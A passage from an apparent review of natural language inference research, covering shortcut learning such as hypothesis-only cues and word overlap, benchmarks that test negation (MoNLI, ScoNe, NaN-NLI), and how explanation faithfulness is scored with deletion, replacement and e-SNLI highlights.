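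A test that replaces a word with its opposite gives clearer evidence that models match words. "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story" differ in one word. The best of the six models got 36% of such pairs right on the familiar genres, and the worst got 6%. On average, the models chose entailment in about 86% of their errors.

Training on the added clause helped one model only with that clause. A simple neural network retrained with "and false is not true" recovered to 69% on the negation test, but dropped to 49% when the researchers used "green is not red" instead.

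### Shortcuts in prompted and recent models

Prompted models can have these problems too, even though they can learn a task from a handful of examples and so have less chance to pick up a dataset's habits. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on prompts with just 16 MNLI examples per label. On HANS, it scored 98.7% where word matching gives the right answer and 7.4% where it doesn't. With SNLI examples, the scores were 91.3% and 31.7%. Sixteen examples per label can hardly teach a model that overlap means entailment, so RoBERTa probably acquired most of that tendency in its earlier training.

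Older fine-tuned models still do badly in recent tests. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT models with ordinary training had accuracies between 1% and 10% on the three kinds of misleading HANS pairs. Product-of-experts training, which discourages a model from learning what a deliberately biased model already predicts, raised accuracy to 54% on pairs with plain word overlap, but only to 15% on pairs with unbroken runs of shared words.

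Larger language models also use shortcuts. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) examines how common the verbs in each sentence are. A broader word is usually also more common, so the hypothesis of an entailed pair tends to have the more common verb, as when "danced" entails "moved". The models tested, most with about 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, used this pattern, and fine-tuning on NLI data made them depend on it more. Negation should make the pattern misleading, because "did not move" entails "did not dance", where the hypothesis has the rarer verb. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) lists word overlap as another pattern that still influences such models, with more than 80% overlap favouring entailment and less than 20% favouring neutral.

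Having a language model write the data doesn't remove the give-away words either. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4. BERT had never trained on GPT-4's sentences, so GPT-4's hypotheses must follow much the same patterns as the crowd workers' hypotheses, and more consistently.

By contrast, a prompted model may do poorly without the premise. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, includes such a test of two versions of Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 77 and 88 with both sentences and between 21 and 29 with the hypothesis alone. These models therefore needed the premise to score well. The paper also cites the results as a sign that the dataset is free of simple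 give-aways, which goes a little too far, since a model that hasn't trained on a dataset's hypotheses has had no chance to learn their quirks.

Current models can also fill a gap in the text from memory. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) studies labelling tasks other than NLI. When a text mentioned only that Sheryl Crow enjoys long walks and has a vegetable garden, GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment. In NLI terms, the text is neutral about her occupation, but the model answered as if the text entailed it. When the text explicitly contradicted what the models remembered, they all followed the text. Memory is therefore most likely to cause errors on neutral pairs, where the right answer depends on noticing that information is missing.

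### What a faithful explanation of a shortcut looks like

Take the man in the red cap and the hypothesis "Nobody wears a cap." A person would explain the contradiction by pointing to his cap. A hypothesis-only model computes its scores as

$$f(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis}) = g(\text{hypothesis}),$$

so the correct attribution for every premise word is exactly zero, and an explanation that highlights "Nobody" and nothing else may be perfectly faithful. It would still do badly against the human highlights in e-SNLI, whose annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence of a contradiction. Marking the explanation down for ignoring the premise would be a mistake, because it was the model that ignored it. An explanation that linked the two mentions of the cap would score better and be false.

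Word matching is harder to recognise because the premise does affect the prediction. If a model decides that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor," a faithful explanation could link "doctor" to "doctor", "paid" to "paid" and "actor" to "actor". These links are real and look like joint reasoning, but they don't show that the model would give the same answer if the doctor and the actor swapped places.

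It would be just as wrong to assume that a model takes a shortcut because one is available. A hypothesis-only score shows that the labels can be guessed without the premise, but DIIN's results on the hard pairs show that a model given both sentences may do more than guess. Finding out whether a model takes the shortcut requires testing that model, for example by changing the premise, using test sets that remove the shortcuts, or planting a cue during training and looking for it in the explanations. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, ran the last kind of experiment on two other tasks and found that attribution shifted towards the planted cue while accuracy on clean data stayed high.

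Accuracy can't replace such checks. McCoy and colleagues' BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI before the extra training and 84.4% after it. Yet it got at most 16% of each kind of misleading HANS pair right before the training, and all of them right afterwards. Both versions correctly predict that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge," but the faithful explanation of that answer may well be different for each.

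## Test sets in which negation decides the answer

A model can score well on SNLI or MNLI without handling negation, because neither dataset tests it much. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) used a program to detect negation in large collections of English text. Between 23% and 30% of the sentences in reviews, conversations and books contained a negation, compared with 1.2% in SNLI. MNLI was close to ordinary English, at about 23%.

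Even when a pair contains a negation, the label often doesn't depend on it. For example, a premise about a man performing with a baton "with no shirt on" entails that a man is doing something with a baton, whatever he is wearing. The researchers read 100 pairs with negation from each dataset and found that dropping the negation would not change the label in 48% of the SNLI pairs and 52% of the MNLI pairs. Among neutral pairs, the figures were 93% and 83%. RoBERTa did as well on the SNLI pairs with negation (91.7%) as on SNLI pairs in general (91.6%), but this is weak evidence that it can reason about negation.

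### Adding "not" to existing pairs

Hossain and colleagues wanted pairs in which the negation mattered more often. They took 500 pairs each from SNLI, MNLI and RTE, an older and much smaller collection with only two labels. They added "not" to the main verb of each sentence, then combined the old and new sentences into three new pairs for every original, 4,500 in all. Annotators labelled each new pair by hand, because the original label doesn't determine the others. Two original pairs, both entailments, show why:

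| Where "not" is | "The lot upon which it is built had been vacant" / "The lot had been vacant" | "Two people are working on computers" / "Two people are near the computers" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | Entailment | Entailment |
| Premise only | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Hypothesis only | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Both | Entailment | Neutral |

The pairs about the lot follow the product of signs because both sentences describe the same fact. The pairs about computers don't, because people who are not working on computers may still be near them.

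RoBERTa trained on SNLI got 51.9% of the new SNLI pairs right and BERT got 44.4%, both below the 56.5% that always answering "neutral" would have scored. The drop was smaller with MNLI, where RoBERTa went from 87.9% on the original pairs to 66.7% on the new ones. The SNLI-trained RoBERTa did best when only the hypothesis contained "not" (63.6%) and got about 46% when the premise contained it. This would be expected, since the premises it was trained on were captions, which almost never contain negation.

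Hossain and colleagues then used some of the new pairs for training and the rest for testing. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 52% to 75% on the SNLI pairs, but only from 64% to 67% on the MNLI pairs. They suggest that such models may be unable to learn the intricacies of negation in MNLI's longer and more varied texts. But they added only about 1,050 new pairs to a training set of several hundred thousand, so the gain could also be small because the model saw too few of them.

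Not every error on these pairs comes from negation. In a sample of the new pairs, annotators could ignore the negation in 42% of those made from SNLI and 43% of those made from MNLI, mostly neutral pairs. For example, in one pair made from RTE, the premise is that Dr. Pridi "was not forced into exile" and that Field Marshal Pibul took power again. This entails that Pibul was a field marshal, with or without the "not".

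### Reversing the relation between two nouns

Geiger and colleagues built a set in which the negation always matters when it is present. They called it Monotonicity NLI, or MoNLI, and made each pair of examples in three steps:

1. Take a sentence from the SNLI training data, such as "The three children are not holding plants."
2. Pick a noun and look up broader and narrower words in WordNet, a database of relations between words. Keep a word only if it also occurs in the SNLI training data and gives a natural sentence. Here, "flowers" can replace "plants".
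3. Use the two sentences as premise and hypothesis in both orders. One order gives entailment and the other gives a neutral pair.

The set has 2,678 pairs. In 1,202 of them "not" applies to the swapped noun, and in the other 1,476 nothing reverses the relation between the nouns. Since the sentences and vocabulary come from SNLI, unfamiliar words can't explain the errors of a model trained on SNLI.

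Four models trained on SNLI were tested. The simplest, a "bag of words", represents a sentence by its words, ignoring their order. The BiLSTM processes the words in order, and ESIM also aligns the words of the two sentences. The last two columns give accuracy after further training on some of the pairs with "not".

| Model | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | With "not", after further training | SNLI, after further training |
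|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 95.5% | 65.9% |
| BiLSTM | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 96.2% | 56.9% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.0% | 90.5% |

BERT's 2.2% is more informative than a score near 50% would have been. Half the pairs are entailments and half are neutral, so a model that guessed, or that always answered "entailment" because the sentences share so many words, would get about 50%. To be wrong 98% of the time, a model has to distinguish the two kinds of pair and mislabel both. BERT's 94.4% on the affirmative pairs shows that it had learned, for instance, that flowers are plants. It apparently applied such relations to the negated pairs as if "not" were missing.

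A model could also score near zero by answering "contradiction" to every pair containing "not", if the scoring counted that answer as an error. The accuracy figure alone can't rule this out, although later results from a related model make it less likely.

Models had little chance to learn the reversal from the training data. Only 38 SNLI training pairs have a negation in both sentences. MNLI has about 18,000 such pairs, or 4% of its total, but adding MNLI to the training data left the results almost unchanged. Many of those pairs may not involve a broader and a narrower word, and Hossain and colleagues found that a model can often ignore the negation in MNLI.

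For the further training, Geiger and colleagues split the pairs with "not" so that no swapped noun occurred in both the training and the test pairs. For example, the models trained on swaps involving people, instruments, food and trees, and were tested on swaps involving dogs, buildings, balls and cars. A model that had memorised which label goes with which two nouns would therefore fail. All four models passed, but only BERT kept its accuracy on SNLI. So the earlier failure came from the training data, not from an inability to learn the pattern.

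However, the test contains some clues to the answer. A BERT model trained from random weights on only the pairs with "not" scored 62.3% on the new nouns, although it had no prior knowledge of what they meant. Since every pair in this test contains "not", a model could also pass by always reversing the relation between the nouns, without checking for a negation.

### Negation that reaches only part of a sentence

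In MoNLI, "not" always applies to the noun that changes between the two sentences. She et al. removed this regularity in ScoNe. They took the 1,202 MoNLI pairs that contain "not" and expanded each into a set of six pairs, with zero, one or two negations that may or may not apply to the noun. The example of the cowboy who did or did not fall off a horse comes from one of these sets.

The table compares DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, and InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, with a program that ignores all negation. DeBERTa was trained either on three general NLI datasets or on those and MoNLI. InstructGPT's scores are for the best of twelve set-ups. The prompt in that set-up contained solved examples and asked for reasoning before the answer.

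| Negations in each sentence | Ignoring negation | DeBERTa, general training | DeBERTa, with MoNLI | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| One, not applying to the noun | 100% | 86% | 88% | 97% |
| Two, neither applying | 100% | 82% | 100% | 98% |
| Two, cancelling each other | 100% | 91% | 9% | 89% |
| One, applying | 0% | 5% | 100% | 69% |
| Two, only one applying | 0% | 5% | 100% | 43% |

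With general training, DeBERTa's scores follow the same pattern as those of the program that ignores negation. It got 86% right when both sentences contained a negation that didn't apply to the noun, so it was not answering "contradiction" for every pair with a negative word. Its 91% on double negation isn't evidence that it can handle negation, because two negations that cancel leave the label unchanged, and ignoring both gives the right answer.

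Training DeBERTa on MoNLI corrected its answers on pairs with one applicable negation but made it fail on pairs with two. Reversing the relation whenever *any* negation applies to the noun would produce this result. That rule makes no mistakes on MoNLI, where no more than one negation ever applies. When DeBERTa also trained on ScoNe, it scored 100% on all six kinds of pair.

InstructGPT's overall accuracy was 82%, but a model could score about 67% by ignoring negation altogether. InstructGPT could still use negation when continuing stories. She et al. also wrote 74 sets of three unfinished stories, such as one about a student who is, or is not, a fan of maths and learns that calculus is compulsory. InstructGPT continued 92% of them sensibly without solved examples and 95% with examples. A poor score on NLI pairs may therefore reflect trouble with the format as well as with negation.

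*Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) tests sub-clausal negation, another kind that does not negate the main claim. In "They saw not one but three dolphins," the word "not" applies only to "one", so the sentence still means that they saw dolphins. The researchers collected 48 such premises, mainly from a reference grammar of English, and wrote about five hypotheses for each, changing the premise as little as possible. The resulting test set, NaN-NLI, has 258 pairs.

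RoBERTa trained on MNLI had an F1 score of 0.58 on these pairs, compared with 0.86 on ordinary MNLI pairs with negation. It labeled every hypothesis correctly for only 12 of the 48 premises. Training on the MNLI pairs from Hossain and colleagues raised this to 14. After this training, the model correctly judged that "Not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake" entails "More than two of them made the mistake," but wrongly judged that it also entails "More than three of them made the mistake." The hardest pairs combined "not" with a quantity, and the model got 56% of them wrong. It made no errors when "not" contrasted two parts of a sentence, as in leaving "not on Friday but on Saturday".

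Some of the labels in NaN-NLI are disputable. Truong and colleagues label "One year ago this company was ranked in the top ten" as contradicting a premise that it was ranked there "not two years ago". RoBERTa predicted "neutral", and many readers would agree, since "not two years ago" can mean any time in the last two years. NaN-NLI covers a wider range of English than MoNLI or ScoNe, but no simple rule determines its labels.

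### Larger models and other languages

Most of these results are from models of 2022 or earlier. In *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) tested nine prompted models with 1.5 to 123 billion parameters. They took pairs from SNLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and discarded the neutral ones. A program then negated the main verb of each hypothesis, or removed an existing negation, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

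For instance, in one premise, *Quay* premiered in New York. The hypothesis "Quay premiered in LA" is false, and "Quay didn't premiere in LA" is true. A model had to answer "True" or "False" to each. If negation caused no trouble, accuracy would be the same for both versions. The table shows how much lower accuracy was on the negated English hypotheses than on the affirmative ones. It lists each family's models from smallest to largest.

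| Models | Parameters (billions) | Drop on FEVER pairs | Drop on SNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3, 8, 70 | 12.2%, 7.4%, 1.4% | 7.6%, 8.6%, 5.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5, 7, 72 | 28.0%, 5.3%, 2.4% | 33.8%, 16.9%, 14.1% |
| Mistral | 12, 22, 123 | 8.6%, 3.6%, 1.5% | 5.2%, 24.3%, 11.1% |

On FEVER, negation hardly hurt the largest models. On SNLI, size helped less, and negation hurt the smallest Mistral model less than the larger ones. Vrabcová and colleagues suggest this is because FEVER premises state the relevant facts, while SNLI leaves more to common sense. SNLI's labels may also be less reliable. Its contradiction labels depend on both sentences describing the same photograph, and a model that doesn't assume this has no reason to accept the negated hypothesis.

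*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that models did poorly on MoNLI, NaN-NLI and Hossain and colleagues' pairs, and that larger models did hardly any better. This conflicts less than it seems to with the 2025 finding, because the 2025 models are newer and were all trained to follow instructions, and the 2025 test has no questions about scope, no double negation and no swaps between broader and narrower words.

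Vrabcová and colleagues also translated the pairs into Czech, German and Ukrainian. On the SNLI pairs, the drop was significantly worse in Czech than in the other three languages. Czech can express a single negation with several negative words, which might mislead a model. But the models had probably also seen less Czech in training, and the use of machine translation may also have contributed. *NegNLI-BR* (Westhelle and Moreira, 2026) has since added a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese.

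The old result on MoNLI still holds for older kinds of model. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, and both scored 6.0% on the test pairs with "not". Such models got nearly everything right when trained directly on MoNLI or ScoNe. Tan and Blanco also gave the models additional training on Wikipedia text, where the task was to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation. At best, this raised RoBERTa's score to 21.5%, still far below chance.

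Three small prompted models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters scored between 43.5% and 49.5% on the same pairs. Unlike BERT's 2.2%, these scores could have many causes, such as giving the same answer every time. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy also differs greatly depending on whether a prefix or the word "not" expresses the same negation. None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do well on MoNLI.

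### Checking explanations against a known rule

For an ordinary SNLI pair, there is no agreed list of what an explanation of a model's answer should mention. MoNLI and ScoNe come closer to providing one. The two sentences in each pair differ in one noun, and the label depends on which noun is broader and whether the negations reverse that relation. If a model follows this rule, a faithful explanation has to include both nouns, the negation and how it changes the label.

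Matched pairs can also be used to test part of an explanation. Removing "not" from both sentences about the children changes the correct label from entailment to neutral. If the model's answer changes too, "not" affected it, and an explanation that gives "not" no role leaves out that effect. If the answer stays the same, an explanation that presents "not" as the reason for the label is doubtful. This test requires removing "not" from both sentences, because deleting it only from the hypothesis pairs "The three children are not holding plants" with "The three children are holding flowers," which is a contradiction and tests something else.

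This check works for models that get the answer wrong. Before the further training, BERT behaved as if "not" were absent, and afterwards it answered 90% of the pairs with "not" correctly. A good explanation method should therefore assign much more importance to "not" after the training than before, even though the architecture and the sentences are the same. A method that highlights "not" equally in both cases may be responding to the word itself rather than to its effect on the prediction.

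Scoring matched pairs together also guards against giving a model too much credit. Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2021) found in *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs* that models that correctly labeled a sentence pair with a negation often mislabeled its counterpart without one. In such cases, the models may have used the negative word as a cue for the label.

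Even a perfect score on every matched pair would not prove that a model follows the rule. The bag-of-words model reached 95.5% on the MoNLI pairs with "not", although it ignores word order and so can't determine what a negation applies to. DeBERTa scored 100% on single negations, and its failure on double ones showed only when ScoNe tested them. She et al. describe two programs that both solve all of ScoNe. One records separately whether each negation applies to the noun, while the other only counts how many do. Accuracy on ScoNe can't distinguish them, and an explanation that describes one would be false of a model that works like the other.

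Geiger and colleagues themselves call success on held-out nouns weak evidence, because there is "no formal relationship" between passing such a test and having a particular internal structure. They then intervened in BERT's internal states, as Doan and colleagues did with newer models in 2026. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that a negation can affect a model's internal states even when the model's answers don't reflect it.

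## How explanations are scored on inference tasks

Researchers mostly score word highlights for faithfulness and plausibility. They measure faithfulness by deleting or replacing words and recording how the model's prediction changes, and plausibility by comparing the highlights with words that people marked. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined scores of both kinds and applied them to seven datasets, including e-SNLI. Other tests, such as asking people to predict the model's answer or to link phrases across the two sentences, suit other kinds of explanation better.

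### Deleting words and keeping words

Let $f_y(x)$ be the probability that a model gives its predicted label $y$ for a sentence pair $x$, and let $R$ be the highlighted words. The two faithfulness scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_y(x) - f_y(x \setminus R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f_y(x) - f_y(R)$$

where $x \setminus R$ is the pair without the highlighted words, and $f_y(R)$ is the probability when the model receives only those words. If the model relied on the highlighted words, deleting them should lower the probability a lot, and keeping only them should hardly lower it. A good explanation therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, which is easy to misread.

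A method that scores every word needs a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues use five, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and average the results. This average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For comprehensiveness, it is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[f_y(x) - f_y(x \setminus R_k)\right],$$

where $K$ is 5, $R_k$ contains the words up to the $k$-th cut-off, and $R_0$ is empty. For sufficiency, $f_y(R_k)$ replaces $f_y(x \setminus R_k)$.

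For the premise "John did not visit the museum" and the hypothesis "John visited the museum," a method might rank "not" highest, followed by "visited", "visit" and both occurrences of "museum". The pair has ten words, so after rounding up, the first three cut-offs each select one word, the fourth selects two and the fifth selects five. The probabilities of contradiction in this table are invented.

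| Selected words | Pair without them | Contradiction | Pair with only them | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | John did not visit the museum / John visited the museum | 0.90 | (empty) / (empty) | 0.33 |
| "not" | John did visit the museum / John visited the museum | 0.04 | not / (empty) | 0.50 |
| "not", "visited" | John did visit the museum / John the museum | 0.20 | not / visited | 0.60 |
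| All five | John did the / John the | 0.30 | not visit museum / visited museum | 0.85 |

For "not" alone, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The averages are

$$\text{AOPC comprehensiveness} = \frac{0 + 3(0.86) + 0.70 + 0.60}{6} \approx 0.65$$

$$\text{AOPC sufficiency} = \frac{0.57 + 3(0.40) + 0.30 + 0.05}{6} \approx 0.35$$

The top-ranked word supplies three of the six terms, so on short pairs these averages depend heavily on a single word.

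A method can also do better than a random ranking on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues computed both scores on e-SNLI for a classifier built on BERT. Ranking words by the classifier's attention weights gave a comprehensiveness of 0.11, slightly better than the random ranking's 0.08, but a sufficiency of 0.58, worse than the random ranking's 0.49. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on partly deleted inputs, did best on both, with a comprehensiveness of 0.44 and a sufficiency of 0.39.

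### Deleting "not" and deleting a noun

Deleting "not" from the museum premise leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. The pair becomes an entailment, so a model that compares the sentences has to change its answer. Deleting "museum" leaves "John did not visit the", which is ungrammatical. If the probability of contradiction again falls to 0.04, comprehensiveness is 0.86 in both cases, but the second fall could come from the missing word or from the broken grammar.

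Recording which label gains the lost probability would help. Deleting "not" should shift it to entailment, and deleting "museum" would more likely shift it to neutral. The formula does not capture this because it tracks only the label the model originally predicted.

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment classifier that treats all ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece" would change the classifier's answer, but so would deleting many other words from positive reviews, including words that express no opinion. Such deletions would change nothing in negative reviews. An NLI model that answers "neutral" to ungrammatical text would have the same problem. Most words would look important in entailments and contradictions, and hardly any would in neutral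 pairs.

Comprehensiveness is also misleading when two negations cancel. Suppose both sentences are "John did not visit the museum." Deleting either "not" turns the entailment into a contradiction, but deleting both restores the entailment. If a model handles all these pairs perfectly, an explanation that correctly highlights both negations has a comprehensiveness of about zero, the same as one that highlights two irrelevant words.

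Sufficiency can help distinguish a classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever the premise contains "not" from one that compares the two sentences. Deleting "not" from the museum premise changes both classifiers' answers. If only "not" remains, the first classifier still answers "contradiction", so the sufficiency of "not" is near zero. The second has nothing left to compare, and its answer is hard to predict because it was never trained on such a fragment.

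### Neutral pairs

Deletion sometimes works well on neutral pairs. If the premise is "A man is walking" and the hypothesis is "A tall man is walking," deleting "tall" makes the pair an entailment, so "tall" gets high comprehensiveness. But many unsupported details are nouns or verbs, and deleting them can leave an ungrammatical sentence. In the pair about an elderly person and an elderly woman, deleting "woman" leaves "There is an elderly in a crowd." A model could easily still predict "neutral", which would give "woman" a comprehensiveness near zero even though it is responsible for the label.

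Sufficiency has the opposite problem. A few leftover words rarely entail or contradict each other, so a model may answer "neutral" whichever words remain, and almost any explanation of a neutral prediction will then look sufficient. DeYoung and colleagues report one average for all of e-SNLI, which hides the difference between labels that separate scores would show.

### Text that the model never saw

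The usual objection to these scores is that they are computed on sentences with words deleted, while models learn from whole sentences. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make this objection more precise in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. The deletion does change this particular model's output, but the model never learned from data how to handle damaged text, so its response depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. People reading an explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

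Hase and colleagues' remedy is to add a damaged copy of every training input that keeps 5% to 50% of its words and the original label. This lowered test accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it changed the explanation scores considerably. For each SNLI pair, they tried many random sets of words and kept the set with the best sufficiency. For ordinary BERT models, these sets had an average sufficiency of −1.5 percentage points, which means the models were more confident on the fragments than on the full pairs. After the extra training, the average was 15.4 points. Good sufficiency had been easy to find in the ordinary models partly because some fragments made them overconfident.

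The remedy causes a problem for negation, because a damaged copy keeps its original label even when "not" has been deleted. If a copy of the museum pair keeps only five of its ten words, "John visit museum" and "visited museum", it is still labelled "contradiction", although it now looks more like an entailment. The extra training also produces a different model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) makes a similar criticism of an older remedy, which retrains the model after deleting the highlighted words, because the result no longer shows whether the explanation was faithful to the model that people actually use.

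Another reply is to replace words instead of deleting them. Harbecke and Alt have a language model propose words for the gap and average the classifier's predictions over them. The score of word $i$ is then

$$a_i = f_y(x) - \sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f_y(x_{\setminus i}, w),$$

where $p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability of word $w$ in the gap. For a RoBERTa model on MNLI, these scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with scores from deletion, so the choice matters.

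In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found a flaw in this kind of replacement. If the language model nearly always puts the original word back, the prediction hardly changes and the word scores near zero, however much the classifier relies on it. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff," BERT put "hot" back with a probability of 0.9997. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero even after the researchers randomised the classifier's last layer. Across e-SNLI, BERT guessed the missing word correctly about 60% of the time. Negation looks especially vulnerable because few words besides "not" and "never" fit the gap in "John did ___ visit the museum".

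The test can also favour the explanation method that changes words in the same way the test does. When Pham and colleagues scored explanations on e-SNLI by deleting words, the deletion method scored better than the replacement method (0.25 against 0.39, where lower is better). When they scored by replacing words, the replacement method did better (0.28 against 0.33). They warn that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can have the same bias, which may have helped LIME in DeYoung and colleagues' results.

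The damage from deleting a single word may also matter less than critics assume. Deleting one word lowered the accuracy of Pham and colleagues' e-SNLI classifier by 4.9 points, while LIME's inputs, which lose about half their words, lowered it by 25.7 points. The objection is therefore more serious for sufficiency, which usually removes most of the pair.

Newer generators write more natural replacements. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that text edited by these generators still resembled the training data of both fine-tuned and instruction-tuned models. But a natural replacement can also change the inference. For example, replacing "museum" with "library" in the premise makes the museum pair neutral.

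Zaman and Belinkov avoid both deletion and replacement by using translations. They run a multilingual model on a sentence pair in English and in another language, match the translated words to the English ones, and check whether an explanation method ranks the matched words similarly in both languages. The methods' scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 on this test, but only 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. The translation test therefore separates the methods much more clearly, though not necessarily in the right order. A method that always gave rare words high scores, regardless of the model, would also be consistent across languages. And a model may rely on different words in different languages, in which case a faithful method should give different rankings.

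### Comparing with random words

Except where researchers plant a known cue during training, nobody has a list of the words a model relied on. A raw score therefore needs something to compare it with. In March 2026, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared each explanation with 50 random sets containing the same number of words. They keep the top 20% of words and alter the rest, either by deleting them or by replacing them with words from other examples, after filtering out words that indicate a label. They then compute

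$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)},$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's score for its prediction on the full input, $s(x_r)$ is the score after the change, and $s(\emptyset)$ is the score for an empty input. NSR stands for normalised score retention, and a value of 1 means that the kept words preserve the whole prediction. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an explanation no better than chance should win about half the time.

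The experiments used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and 500 examples from each dataset. The table gives win rates on e-SNLI for words ranked by attention weights or by gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word.

| Model | Attention, deletion | Attention, replacement | Gradient, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0% | 68.2% | 29.5% |
| LFM2 | 66.6% | 65.5% | 45.3% |
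| Llama 3.2 | 86.4% | 42.6% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.2% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3% | 77.5% | 53.9% |
| Mistral | 71.1% | 67.5% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek | 63.7% | 65.5% | 55.2% |

Basu and Chakraborty got similar results for most models whether they deleted or replaced the other words. The exception is Llama 3.2, whose attention scores look excellent under deletion and worse than random under replacement. Its gradient scores stayed at about 83% under both, so for this model deletion slightly favors attention, while replacement strongly favors gradients.

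Across four English datasets, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and ranking method had win rates below 50% under deletion. Only two of the 18 were on e-SNLI, and both used gradients. Many of the others involved sentiment, where gradients sometimes ranked words like "a" above "gorgeous".

Highlighted words can have a high win rate without preserving most of the prediction, because they only have to preserve more of it than random words do. A perfect explanation can also win less than 100% of the time. For the classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever the premise contains "not", a random fifth of the words will include "not" 20% of the time and preserve the prediction just as well as the correct explanation. Since ties don't count as wins, the correct explanation would win only about 80% of the time, and its p-value on a single pair would be about 0.2. This may partly explain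 why none of the four methods that Basu and Chakraborty tried on a BERT model gave a statistically significant result on any of 417 e-SNLI pairs.

They also compared win rates with human highlights for three of the models on e-SNLI. The correlation was close to zero for every model and method, ranging from −0.02 to 0.03. Each test used roughly 350 to 490 pairs, so it might have missed a correlation below about 0.14, but not a strong one. The lack of correlation is to be expected for GPT-2, because the highlights justify the correct label and GPT-2 usually chose another one. Its accuracy on e-SNLI was between 31% and 34%, depending on the prompt, which is about what guessing would give.

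### What e-SNLI's annotators could highlight

Camburu and colleagues gave e-SNLI's 6,325 crowd workers the correct label with every pair, and the rules for highlighting and explaining depended on that label.

| Label | Words to highlight | What the reason had to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one in the premise | Every part of the hypothesis that the premise didn't repeat |
| Contradiction | At least one in each sentence | At least one conflict |
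| Neutral | Only words in the hypothesis | At least one unsupported detail |

The program rejected explanations that were shorter than three tokens, copied a sentence, or used only highlighted words. Camburu and colleagues also searched for uninformative templates, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that matched one.

To score a method against these highlights, researchers count the words that both marked. Precision is the share of the method's words that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the person's words that the method found. The F1 score combines the two:

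$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The rules affect this score directly. In the pair about the elderly woman, an annotator could highlight "woman" but not "person", which is in the premise. A method that marks both words has a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67, while a method that marks only "woman" has an F1 of 1. On every neutral pair, any premise word that a method marks counts as an error, even if the model used that word.

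Camburu and colleagues also told annotators to focus on what was not obvious, rather than on parts the hypothesis repeats from the premise. On the museum pair, an annotator might therefore highlight only "not" and "visited". Suppose a method also marks "visit" and both occurrences of "museum", because the model checked that the sentences were about the same visit. Its precision falls to 2/5 and its F1 to 0.57. Human highlights of this kind tend to leave out the matching event, which a model needs to tell the museum pair from the library pair.

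DeYoung and colleagues report high agreement between e-SNLI's annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they compared each of the three annotators with the majority, which includes that annotator's own marks, so two annotators would probably agree less with each other. The way researchers combine the three annotators' marks also affects the scores. Pham and colleagues found that deletion beat replacement by 0.02 in F1 when they used words that at least two annotators had marked, and by 0.06 when they required all three.

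### Different reasons for the same label

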